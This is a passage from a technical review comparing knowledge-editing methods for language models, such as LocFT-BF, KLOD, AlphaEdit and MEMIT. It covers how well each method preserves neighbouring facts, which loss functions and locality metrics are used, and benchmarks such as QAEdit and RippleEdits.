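On CounterFact, where the preservation prompts are about neighbours, LocFT-BF changed the model's top prediction about 98% of the time. AlphaEdit scored 15.80, which is better but still poor. On ZsRE, where the questions are unrelated to the edits, LocFT-BF preserved more than AlphaEdit and also made stronger edits. For neighbour facts on this model, well-run fine-tuning preserves less than direct editing unless the loss is also changed, and the ZsRE results alone would not show this.

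AlphaEdit's lead over LocFT-BF on CounterFact may be partly due to weaker edits, since a fifth of its edits failed. But its edits carried over to other wordings slightly more often than LocFT-BF's, so weakness is unlikely to explain the whole difference. AlphaEdit also doesn't lead on every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0 for efficacy and 0.07 for locality, while LocFT-BF scored 99.63 and 8.13.

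LocFT-BF did less badly on Qwen, where it trains layer 6, than on Llama 3, where it trains layer 22. This is consistent with training early layers doing less harm to neighbouring facts, but it can't settle the matter because the models themselves differ. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) examines the general issue, treating the training objective and the region trained as jointly determining how well a model learns an edit, transfers it to other wordings and confines it. Running the layer search again with locality as one of the measures would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of layer 22.

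The low CounterFact scores are also not comparable with AlphaEdit's 67.9 from Fang and colleagues, who used an easier test that compares the old answer with the new one.

### A disagreement about general ability

The two papers' results on general ability agree for LocFT-BF after ZsRE edits but not after CounterFact edits. Their figures for AlphaEdit differ on both datasets. All scores in the table are for Llama 3 after 3,000 edits.

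| Method and dataset | Yang and colleagues, before | After | Jeong and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF, ZsRE | 57.3 | 57.0 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| LocFT-BF, CounterFact | 57.3 | 57.1 | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 57.3 | 54.7 | 62.1 | 35.3 |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 57.3 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 25.5 |

The two groups' scores for the unedited model differ even though both used the same five tests, so they must have run the tests differently. That can't explain a fall of 20 points, because each group tested the model the same way before and after editing. A badly chosen learning rate is also an unlikely cause, because Jeong and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets (a learning rate of 0.0005, batches of 100 and 25 epochs) and found no loss on ZsRE.

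One possible explanation is that the loss covers very little of the text. Jeong and colleagues report that only 40 of their 3,000 CounterFact answers have more than one token, so nearly every CounterFact edit seems to have trained the model on a single prediction, with no loss on the text that followed. Wang and colleagues attributed the repetitive text in their experiments to a similarly narrow loss. The damage would be smaller on ZsRE, because 77% of its answers have several tokens. If Yang and colleagues also trained the model to produce an end-of-answer marker, they would have avoided some of this damage.

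That is only a guess, but running LocFT-BF with and without such a marker would test it. It also doesn't explain AlphaEdit's drop on ZsRE, where the two groups may have used different software. Jeong and colleagues ran the version in EasyEdit, a toolkit for editing experiments, while Yang and colleagues kept the official configuration apart from the batch size. Such differences can have large effects. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in another training library, its generalisation on CounterFact rose from 33.2 to 71.5, which they attribute partly to how the two libraries average the loss over tokens.

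### Two edits with the same loss

Jeong and colleagues attribute the damage to neighbouring facts to the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the target token and not on how the remaining probability is divided. In an invented example with a four-token vocabulary, two different edits both raise the probability of "Nintendo" after "TextEdit, a product of" to 0.85. The loss is the same for both, however each edit divides the remaining 0.15 among the other three tokens.

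| Token | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Apple | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Microsoft | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sony | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Both edits give a cross-entropy of −log 0.85, or 0.16. But edit A keeps the other three tokens in their original proportions of 10 : 4 : 1, so the model still ranks Apple as the most likely maker of TextEdit if Nintendo is ruled out. Edit B reverses those proportions, which unintentionally changes what the model has learned about Apple and Sony.

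Gradient descent on the cross-entropy does not specifically target edit B, but it does not follow edit A either. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and training lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to its current probability. The initial downward push is therefore 0.60 on "Apple", 0.24 on "Microsoft" and 0.06 on "Sony". If a step of size 1 were applied directly to the scores, the ratio of Apple's probability to Sony's would fall from 10 : 1 to about 5.8 : 1.

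The loss is particularly bad for neighbours because the token it suppresses most is usually the edited fact's old answer, which is also the correct answer for every neighbour. Making "Apple" unlikely for TextEdit may therefore also make it unlikely for the Macintosh File System, even if "Nintendo" never becomes the top answer there.

Jeong and colleagues found that, with a loss that covered only the new answer, the model's top prediction changed on 98.0% of CounterFact's locality tests. On 19.0% of the tests, the model switched to the new answer from the same record, as when it gives "Nintendo" for the file system. On another 79.0%, it switched to something else. Some of these other answers may have come from the remaining 2,999 edits, because the count compares each neighbour only with its own edit. Still, copying the new answer to its neighbours is clearly not the only form of damage.

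### KLOD's three terms

KLOD trains the same matrix as LocFT-BF in the same breadth-first order, but replaces the cross-entropy with

loss = *T* + 0.6*N* + 1.2*F*

*T* teaches the new answer. If *p* is the probability of the correct token, then

*T* = max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

In the example, *p* starts at 0.10 and *T* at 3.93. *T* falls to zero when *p* reaches 0.85, and then no longer drives *p* higher. Cross-entropy still does, because it keeps falling as *p* rises past 0.85 towards 1.

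*N* preserves the proportions among the other tokens. It removes the new answer from the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unedited model's rescaled probabilities *q*₀ to the edited model's, *q*:

*N* = Σ *q*₀(*v*) log(*q*₀(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), summed over every token *v* except the new answer

Before editing, the rescaled probabilities of Apple, Microsoft and Sony are 0.667, 0.267 and 0.067. Edit A leaves them unchanged, so *N* is 0. Edit B swaps the probabilities of Apple and Sony, so *N* is 1.38. The two edits therefore have different full losses, even though they have the same cross-entropy.

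Removing the new answer first is important because otherwise the penalty would work against the edit as well as its side effects. An ordinary divergence over all four tokens would be 1.40 for edit A, because it counts the intended increase in the probability of "Nintendo" as a departure from the original.

*F* applies an ordinary divergence to the words of the prompt. For example, the edited model should predict the same continuations after "TextEdit, a" as the unedited one, because the edit concerns only what follows "a product of". Both *N* and *F* require the unedited model's predictions for each training sentence, so KLOD is slower than LocFT-BF. On Llama 3, each CounterFact edit takes 0.37 seconds with KLOD and 0.16 seconds with LocFT-BF.

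### What each term contributes

Jeong and colleagues removed the terms in turn. On CounterFact with Llama 3, efficacy was above 99 in every run.

| Loss | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Without *F* | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| Without *F*, and with *N* covering all tokens | 53.72 | 32.90 | 57.72 |
| Without *N* | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
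| *T* alone | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |

Without the other loss terms, stopping at 0.85 did almost nothing to preserve neighbouring facts. This is expected from the algebra, because until *T* reaches the threshold, it pushes the scores in the same direction as cross-entropy, but more strongly. It therefore suppresses "Apple" just as much relative to the other wrong answers.

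The row without *N* is the most informative for judging the earlier claims about fine-tuning. Preserving predictions within the prompt brought general ability back to 60.78, close to the unedited model's 62.11, but locality was only 9.15. Judged by general ability alone, this model would have seemed almost undamaged, so LocFT-BF's good general ability scores are little evidence that it preserves neighbouring facts.

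*T* did improve locality when combined with *N*. Locality fell from 41.30 to 26.77 when Jeong and colleagues replaced *T* with cross-entropy, although generalisation improved a little. On ZsRE, the two preserving terms, *N* and *F*, were about equally useful. Locality was 50.93 with *T* alone, about 82 with either *N* or *F* added, and 86.47 with both.

KLOD's advantage also held across three runs with different random shuffles of the same CounterFact edits, where its locality averaged 46.5 and LocFT-BF's averaged 1.9. Jeong and colleagues chose KLOD's settings on 500 separate ZsRE edits, so they did not tune it to the CounterFact test. With 150,000 ZsRE edits, KLOD's locality was still around 60, against roughly 30 for LocFT-BF, while the two methods' efficacy and generalisation remained similar.

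### How much is due to a weaker edit?

KLOD scores 47.37 for generalisation on CounterFact with Llama 3, compared with 55.83 for LocFT-BF, so some of its locality might come from teaching the edits less thoroughly. This can be checked by varying the threshold, which is set at 0.85. Many edits fail when the threshold is below about 0.4, but most succeed once it is above 0.5. Raising it further increases generalisation and lowers locality.

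At the highest setting, where *T* makes the new answer almost certain, KLOD scored 62.35 on generalisation, 19.48 on locality and 57.65 on general ability. Its edits carried over to other wordings more often than LocFT-BF's, and it still preserved about ten times as many neighbour predictions. Weaker edits therefore don't fully explain its advantage over LocFT-BF. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD had higher generalisation and locality than LocFT-BF even at 0.85.

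The comparison with AlphaEdit changes much more. At the 0.85 threshold, KLOD's locality is 29 points higher than AlphaEdit's, but its generalisation is 12 points lower. At the highest threshold, KLOD generalises slightly better (62.35 against 59.40), but its lead in locality is less than 4 points. KLOD is still the better method in this experiment, because it made nearly all its edits and kept far more general ability, while AlphaEdit missed a fifth of its edits. But when generalisation is equal, good fine-tuning preserves neighbouring facts only slightly better than direct editing, and a better-configured AlphaEdit might remove the difference.

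### OVERTONE and a reference that moves

Different researchers got very different results from an earlier attempt to improve the loss. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, observed that some tokens of an answer are harder to learn than others. If the new president is Donald Trump, the model has to learn "Donald", but after that word it already expects "Trump". Training with cross-entropy continues on both tokens, so the model becomes far too certain of the easy one while it is still learning the hard one.

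Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own target. This target mixes the correct token with the model's current predictions, after discarding the least likely ones, instead of giving the correct token a probability of 1. Training on a token stops once the model's predictions are close enough to this mixture. If the mixture would not make the correct token the most likely, OVERTONE uses the ordinary target.

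On single edits with LoRA on Llama 2, OVERTONE raised locality from 30.4 to 87.2 on ZsRE and from 10.0 to 57.9 on a set of counterfactual Wikidata edits, and all the edits still succeeded. But in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, with 3,000 CounterFact edits, OVERTONE scored 1.83, no better than plain cross-entropy.

Jeong and colleagues wrote their own version of OVERTONE because no official code was available, and they did not tune it for this setting, so the reimplementation may be faulty. OVERTONE's design suggests another reason. Its training target mixes in the current model's predictions. During a single edit, that model is still close to the original, but after thousands of updates its predictions contain the accumulated damage, which the target then helps preserve. KLOD instead compares every update with the unedited model.

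When Liu and colleagues tried the unedited model's predictions, locality dropped from 87.2 to 51.6, which they attribute to conflict with outdated knowledge. This result need not count against KLOD, because their mixture kept the old answer in competition with the new one. When the unedited model gives "Apple" a much higher probability than "Nintendo", a mixture that adds only a small weight to "Nintendo" still ranks "Apple" first, and OVERTONE uses ordinary cross-entropy instead. KLOD avoids the conflict by removing the new answer before comparing the rest.

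### Preserving neighbours without training on any

Every term in KLOD's loss uses only the sentence that states the edit, so the training data doesn't need to mention the Macintosh File System or any other Apple product. Fine-tuning can also protect neighbouring facts, then, without adding facts to the training data. Much of the damage comes from how the loss treats the edited prompt, and changing the loss on that prompt can reduce it.

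With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance which facts are at risk, and there is no list of added facts that could include a false one. Like TNF-DA's penalty, KLOD's preserving terms keep the unedited model's predictions, right or wrong. This is preservation in the strict sense, but a user might prefer to have the errors corrected.

KLOD's design also limits it, because none of its terms measures whether "Nintendo" has become more likely after "Macintosh File System, a product of". With the full loss, 55.3 points of damage remained on CounterFact, and 12.0 of those came from the model switching to the new answer from the same record, down from 19.0 with *T* alone. An added fact about an Apple product penalises this kind of error. The two approaches therefore seem complementary, and TNF-DA's penalty on prompts with the same relation could be added to KLOD's loss.

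It is still unknown whether KLOD or added facts preserve more knowledge. None of the methods that Jeong and colleagues tested trains on facts to be kept, and there seems to be no later published comparison. The existing scores aren't comparable, because Gangadhar and Stratos's 72.0 comes from GPT-J and an easier test, while KLOD's 44.75 comes from Llama 3. A direct comparison would train the same matrix on LocFT-BF's 3,000 CounterFact edits with added facts, with KLOD's loss, and with both. Varying KLOD's threshold already gives a curve of locality against generalisation, so one would only need to check whether the results with added facts lie above it.

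## Whether the results hold under stricter and more realistic tests

A locality score depends on which prompts the researchers test, which answer they count as correct, how closely the model's output must match it, and how the unedited model would have scored. Papers on model editing differ in all of these, so comparing scores across papers does not show which method is better.

### One neighbour prompt, three scores

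Suppose a model has been edited to give Nintendo as the maker of TextEdit, and an experimenter tests it on the neighbour prompt "Macintosh File System, a product of". The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Nintendo | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The edited model now gives "Microsoft" as the most probable maker of the Macintosh File System. It still passes the success test that Meng and colleagues devised for CounterFact, because "Apple" remains four times as likely as "Nintendo". It fails on accuracy, because its top answer is wrong, and on agreement, which requires the top answer to be the same as before the edit.

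Accuracy and agreement with the unedited model can give different results when the unedited model was already wrong. Suppose it named Microsoft as the maker of another Apple product. If the edited model gives the same answer, it is marked inaccurate even though the edit changed nothing. If the edit happens to change the answer to Apple, accuracy rises and agreement falls. This is how an edited model can score higher on accuracy than the unedited one on ZsRE.

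The choice of measure strongly affects the result. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and scored the same edited model on success, accuracy and agreement. Success fell from 89.3 to 87.7, accuracy rose from 21.3 to 23.4, and agreement, judged on the first token of the answer, fell from 100 to 76.8. The edits therefore look almost harmless by the first measure, slightly beneficial by the second, and damaging to nearly a quarter of the neighbours by the third.

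### What the usual scores miss

Liu, Xu and colleagues make three main criticisms of scores based on a dataset's answers, and they checked how often each problem arises. They put 2,000 preservation questions each from ZsRE and CounterFact to the unedited Llama 3 and had another language model judge the replies. Only 33% of the ZsRE replies and 51% of the CounterFact replies agreed with the dataset's answers. For the rest, a score based on the dataset's answer can't show whether the edited model still gives its original answer.

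Exact matching also penalises correct answers that use different words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the ZsRE questions where the judge found agreement, Llama 3 still produced the dataset's exact tokens only 0.5% of the time. The tested version is tuned to follow instructions and may well answer in full sentences, which would explain much of this low rate.

Their remaining criticism concerns answers of several tokens. A common score, here called token accuracy, checks each token separately, with the correct earlier tokens supplied. A model can therefore predict "Technology" after "Illinois Institute of" even if it has not learned where the person works. On ZsRE questions that Llama 3 could not answer, its token accuracy was 37.6%, only slightly below the 40.6% on questions it could answer. Most of that score evidently comes from predicting familiar phrases.

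Their alternative ignores the dataset's answers and compares the model's predictions before and after the edit. One version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The other is easier to interpret. If *S* is the set of the *k* most probable tokens before the edit and *S*′ the set afterwards, then

top-*k* overlap = |*S* ∩ *S*′| / *k*

In the Macintosh example, the top-1 overlap is 0 because "Microsoft" has replaced "Apple" as the top word, but the top-2 overlap is 1 because the top two words are still the same. Varying *k* changes which disturbances the measure detects.

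The measures were compared at different values of λ, the weight that MEMIT's formula gives to preserving old keys. A lower λ should mean more disturbance. These are the CounterFact results for Llama 3.

| λ | Success | Accuracy | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 21.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 95.4 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 23.4 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 74.1 |

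Success changed by 2.6 points across a ten-thousandfold change in λ, while top-1 overlap changed by 21.3 points. The contrast is smaller on other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, success fell from 85.5 to 68.5 over the same range, so success can reveal damage when the damage is large enough.

Overlap can fall even when a model has lost no knowledge. For example, an edited model might reply "Apple" where it used to reply "The maker is Apple", which changes the first token but not the answer. Format changes like this probably explain some of the result on ZsRE, where MEMIT at its usual setting kept the first token for only 43.6% of questions while token accuracy went up. Also, if a measure follows λ closely, that shows only that it is sensitive to disturbance in general, which need not be a loss of facts.

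The new measure changes the rankings. Among ten editors tested on ZsRE, PMET came second by token accuracy but ninth by top-1 overlap. AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on token accuracy, 45.3 to 43.3, but trailed it on overlap, 32.6 to 46.0. The test applied all the edits in one batch, whereas AlphaEdit is strongest on successive batches. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that AlphaEdit's projection preserves other knowledge.

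Liu, Xu and colleagues also compared each measure's ranking of the ten editors on CounterFact with its ranking on ZsRE, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.28 for accuracy. They report −0.09 for the other conventional scores, but that figure compares success on CounterFact with token accuracy on ZsRE, and two different measures could easily rank the editors differently.

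Neither plain nor neighbour-augmented fine-tuning was among the ten methods, so nobody knows how Gangadhar and Stratos's method would rank. It might score poorly on any measure of agreement with the unedited model, because it trains the model towards the dataset's answers, and each error it corrects would count as a change.

### Putting the edit in front of the neighbour

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) makes the test harder in another way, by changing the prompt. It introduced CounterFact+, which places the edited statement before each neighbour prompt. In the running example, the model would read "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo. Macintosh File System, a product of" and should still continue with "Apple".

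This test resembles ordinary use, because people who ask about a corrected fact often go on to ask about related ones, with the new answer already in the text. An edit that leaves "Apple" only slightly more likely than "Nintendo" could pass the original test but fail this one. The sentence might distract an unedited model too, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same prompt.

SAUL joins each edit to a random fact during training, which is almost exactly the format of CounterFact+, so it ought to do well on that test. Gangadhar and Stratos's original recipe trains on each fact separately, so there is less reason to expect its protection of neighbouring facts to hold once the edit is in the prompt. Testing both on CounterFact+ would take little work.

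### Teacher forcing

Token accuracy relies on teacher forcing, which is useful in training but reveals part of the answer in a test. Suppose an edited model begins its answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Albert". The testing program marks that token wrong, then supplies "Wilhelm" and gives credit if the model continues with "Conrad". In ordinary use, the model would continue from "Albert".

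Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other conveniences had raised reported scores. (Wanli Yang is also the lead author of the LocFT-BF paper.) They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used it to test edits meant to correct a model's wrong answers. Averaged over six methods, single edits to Llama 2 succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic testing, compared with roughly 96% under the usual testing.

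Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that fall. Yang and colleagues changed four things, and their controlled tests on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 make it possible to separate the effects. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Testing condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring, with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add a short task instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
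| Let the model continue from its own output | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. Letting the model decide where to stop lowered them more, by 17 to 23 points. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, and the usual tests cut the text off before this. Without the task instruction, letting the model decide where to stop lowered FT-M's score from 100 to 20.2. FT-M's loss covers only the answer tokens, so the result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for the repetitive text they saw after fine-tuning.

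Realistic scoring removes most of the apparent differences in efficacy here, leaving the three methods within three points of each other, but the differences in locality remain. After single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, FT-M scored 24.3 for locality and ROME 93.1 under the usual scoring, compared with 13.8 and 84.5 under realistic scoring. On ZsRE's unrelated questions the gap grew, because FT-M fell from 95.3 to 59.7 and ROME only from 99.4 to 92.3. FT-M trains on the edit alone, with no neighbour facts, so these figures strengthen the old case against plain fine-tuning but do not test the claim about neighbour-augmented fine-tuning.

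Results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one after another. Under realistic scoring on QAEdit, FT-M still answered 53.1% of the edited questions correctly on Llama 2, 45.4% on Mistral-7B and 22.9% on Llama 3, while ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2% on any of them. But FT-M's locality was 7.2, 20.4 and 0.4 on the same models, so it led in retaining edits, and there was little preservation left to compare. The later LocFT-BF experiments found that making edits one at a time also hurts fine-tuning. MEMIT did best when all the edits were made in a single batch, but neither FT-M nor MEMIT exceeded 30% at any batch size after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.

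More recent work has begun to adopt stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses generation from the model's own output as a core measure, on the grounds that teacher forcing tends to overstate what a model can do.

The objection about teacher forcing does little to undermine the published CounterFact scores on neighbours, because nearly all CounterFact answers are one token long and teacher forcing can't help with a one-token answer. This is partly because the test is so narrow, as it doesn't cover any of the text after the answer.

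### Editing with whole passages

In practice, corrections often come as a paragraph rather than a subject-relation-object triple. Earlier papers had reported that fine-tuning did badly at teaching a model a whole passage. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that poor settings were the cause. They compared several versions of fine-tuning, varying which layers and matrices they trained, which tokens counted towards the loss, and whether the text followed the model's usual chat format.

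The best version, FT-UKE, trains one feed-forward matrix in a single layer, computes the loss on every token of the new text, and uses the chat format. When Xiong and colleagues trained the same matrix but computed the loss on only the final prediction token, the overall score fell by about 50 points. Leaving out the chat format lowered the word-overlap score of a version that used AdaLoRA by about 14 points. The published drop for FT-UKE itself is 28 points, but the scores behind that figure are identical to AlphaEdit's on Qwen2.5, so they are probably a copying error. The choice of loss and the choice of format don't involve neighbouring facts, but both could make fine-tuning look worse than it is.

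They also built locality tests, because the existing datasets for this task had none. For each edit they retrieved a Wikipedia passage on a similar subject that did not contain the edited facts, drew another passage at random, and added a short unrelated fact. They compared the model's output before and after the edit using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. The score measures agreement with the unedited model, which therefore scores 100. They also measured similarity in meaning.

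The strongest existing competitor was AnyEdit. Like MEMIT, it searches for internal vectors that would produce the new text, but it then changes all the weights in one layer to obtain them. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for single edits, and the last column is the arithmetic mean of the other three.

| Model and dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
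| Llama 3, UnKEBench | AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3, UnKEBench | FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3, AKEW | AnyEdit | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3, AKEW | FT-UKE | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5, UnKEBench | AnyEdit | 97.0 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5, UnKEBench | FT-UKE | 99.9 | 97.0 | 41.4 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5, AKEW | AnyEdit | 97.6 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 59.0 |
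| Qwen2.5, AKEW | FT-UKE | 100.0 | 71.1 | 38.8 | 70.0 |

FT-UKE has a higher average than AnyEdit in all four comparisons because it generalises better. Its locality is worse in three of the four, and it scores lower in all four on passages about similar subjects, which are the closest this test comes to neighbour facts. On Qwen2.5, FT-UKE scored 41.6 and 37.1 on these passages in the two datasets, while AnyEdit scored 54.4 and 47.3. AlphaEdit had better locality than either method on Llama 3, but it had learned almost nothing. Its efficacy on UnKEBench was 26.8, compared with 23.7 for the unedited model.

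FT-UKE's training data included no neighbouring facts or other facts to be kept, whereas AnyEdit used 20 samples of the original model's output to limit unintended changes. In Gangadhar and Stratos's experiments, only the fine-tuned model had data for preserving other facts. Here only the direct editor has such data, and it usually preserves more than the fine-tuned model. This would be expected if the preservation data mattered more than the method of changing the weights, but AnyEdit differs from FT-UKE in too many other ways for this to be a proper test.

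Xiong and colleagues repeated the locality test with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, as earlier work on passages had done. After AKEW edits to Llama 3, MMLU scores barely differed between methods, and none was more than 1.2 points below the unedited model. FT-UKE lost 0.35 points on MMLU, but its ROUGE-L locality was only 48.5. Rewording a reply lowers ROUGE-L even when the content is intact, so the true damage lies somewhere between the two estimates.

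### Half a million real updates

Most of these experiments teach models falsehoods or correct their answers to isolated questions. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, studied the stream of changes that a deployed model would face. Their dataset, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They divided it by date into eight batches of 26,790 to 121,754 items and updated five models with each batch in turn.

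The locality test paired each update with a fact that had a similar subject and relation but a different answer. This is more demanding than a random ZsRE question, and it differs from a CounterFact neighbour, which shares the edited fact's old answer.

On Llama 2, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate copy of some weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, at ten epochs per batch, did better than all of them on average over the full sequence, including on locality. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but then its scores declined, and locality eventually fell to the unedited model's level or below it.

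Thede and colleagues largely prevented the decline by merging models. After each batch, they blended the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones, using an interpolation weight of 0.25. The merged model learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after roughly 100,000 updates, with very little forgetting. Merging is another way to protect old knowledge that doesn't require a list of facts to keep.

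Thede and colleagues fine-tuned only on the updates and kept the locality questions for testing, so this experiment doesn't test neighbour-augmented fine-tuning either. The results are strong evidence that fine-tuning copes better than ROME or MEMIT with a long stream of real changes, but the comparison left out AlphaEdit, which is designed for successive edits.

The locality score also needs careful interpretation because it counts correct answers. It improved even when Thede and colleagues left the weights alone and had the model look up stored updates before replying. Looking things up can't preserve knowledge better than an untouched model does, so part of any gain in the score must come from better answers. This retrieval method beat every other approach on the single-fact tests, but took up to twice as long per answer.

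### A different kind of language model

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) adapted MEMIT to such models and compared it with fine-tuning under a limit on the size of the update, similar to the 2022 baseline. They tried several limits and reported the best result. The table gives their results for LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model, after 500 CounterFact edits made together.

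| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited fine-tuning | 99 | 28 | 22 |
| MEMIT | 91 | 56 | 19 |
| MEMIT with partly filled answers | 95 | 64 | 18 |

The last row includes a correction for longer answers. Standard MEMIT computes its edit with every blank in the answer empty, and the edit can fail once the model has filled some of them in. On another dataset, its efficacy on LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token ones. Including partly filled answers in the calculation raised the four-token figure to 73%. MEMIT on Llama 3 fell only from 98% to 89%, a decline that would not show up with CounterFact's short answers.

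Direct edits carried over to rewordings at least twice as often as fine-tuned ones, with roughly equal locality, but the locality scores are a weak basis for comparing preservation. Park and Jo counted a neighbour as preserved only if the model generated the dataset's answer, and LLaDA did so for 17.7% of neighbours before any editing. Fine-tuning's locality score of 22 is above that baseline, so it can't reflect only what survived. The test also can't detect changes in the many neighbours that LLaDA got wrong from the start. General ability was almost unchanged after fine-tuning, at 76.2 compared with 76.3 before.

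Park and Jo don't mention any neighbouring facts or rewordings in their fine-tuning data. The low generalisation score matches what Meng and colleagues found with limited fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL. Gangadhar and Stratos largely fixed the same problem on GPT-J by adding generated openings to the training prompts. Nobody seems to have tried that on a masked diffusion model. Since it takes little effort, it would be the obvious next step before concluding that direct editing suits these models better.

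## Related facts that should change with the edit

The comparisons so far measure how well a method leaves other facts unchanged. But some related facts should change with the edited one. If none of them do, the model has only learned a new sentence that contradicts much of its existing knowledge.

### Changing a person's mother

In an invented family, an edit changes Ana's mother from Beth to Clara. Beth has a son, Ben, with Ana's father, Felix. Clara has a daughter, Dora. Beth's mother is Gwen, and Clara's is Eve.

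| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ana's maternal grandmother? | Gwen | Eve |
| Who are Clara's children? | Dora | Dora and Ana |
| Who are Ana's siblings? | Ben | Ben and Dora |
| Who is Ana's father? | Felix | Felix |
| Where was Ana born? | Ankara | Ankara |
| Who is Ben's mother? | Beth | Beth |

Ana's maternal grandparents change. She gains a sister, and Ben becomes her half-brother because they still share a father. Her paternal grandparents stay the same, and so does her birthplace, since the edit doesn't mention it.

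Only the question about Ben's mother concerns a neighbour fact, and every question in CounterFact's locality test would be of that kind. An edited model could answer all of them correctly and still name Gwen as Ana's grandmother.

The distinction also affects which facts are safe to add in fine-tuning. Training the model to keep "Ana's maternal grandmother is Gwen" works against the edit. A random draw will rarely include such a fact, but a search for the facts most similar to the edit, which Gangadhar and Stratos used for single edits, is more likely to. Scores based on agreement with the unedited model have a similar weakness, because if the grandmother question is among the tests, the correct change from Gwen to Eve is counted as damage.

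### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, all from Wikidata. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For "mother", the dependent relations include siblings, aunts and uncles.

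The benchmark has six criteria, shown here with questions about Ana's family.

| Criterion | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Clara's children? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Ana's mother? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who is the mother of the founder of Ana's company? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The edited question, with Ana's full name | Yes |
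| Preservation | After an edit adds a sibling, who are the others? | No |
| Relation specificity | Where was Ana born? | No |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. A perfect edit would therefore score 100 on every criterion. The table gives the accuracy of three direct editors on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts.

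| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The low scores in the first three columns show that the edits mostly failed to spread to their consequences. The last column, which measures preservation, is more surprising. After an edit to one fact about a subject, the model correctly answered fewer than two in five questions about the subject's other properties. ROME had scored 75.4 for locality on CounterFact with the same model. The tests differ, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the answer and CounterFact only compares two probabilities. But ROME is also likely to do more damage to facts about the edited subject, because every prompt about Ana retrieves the altered value, while a prompt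 about Ben receives only a share of the change.

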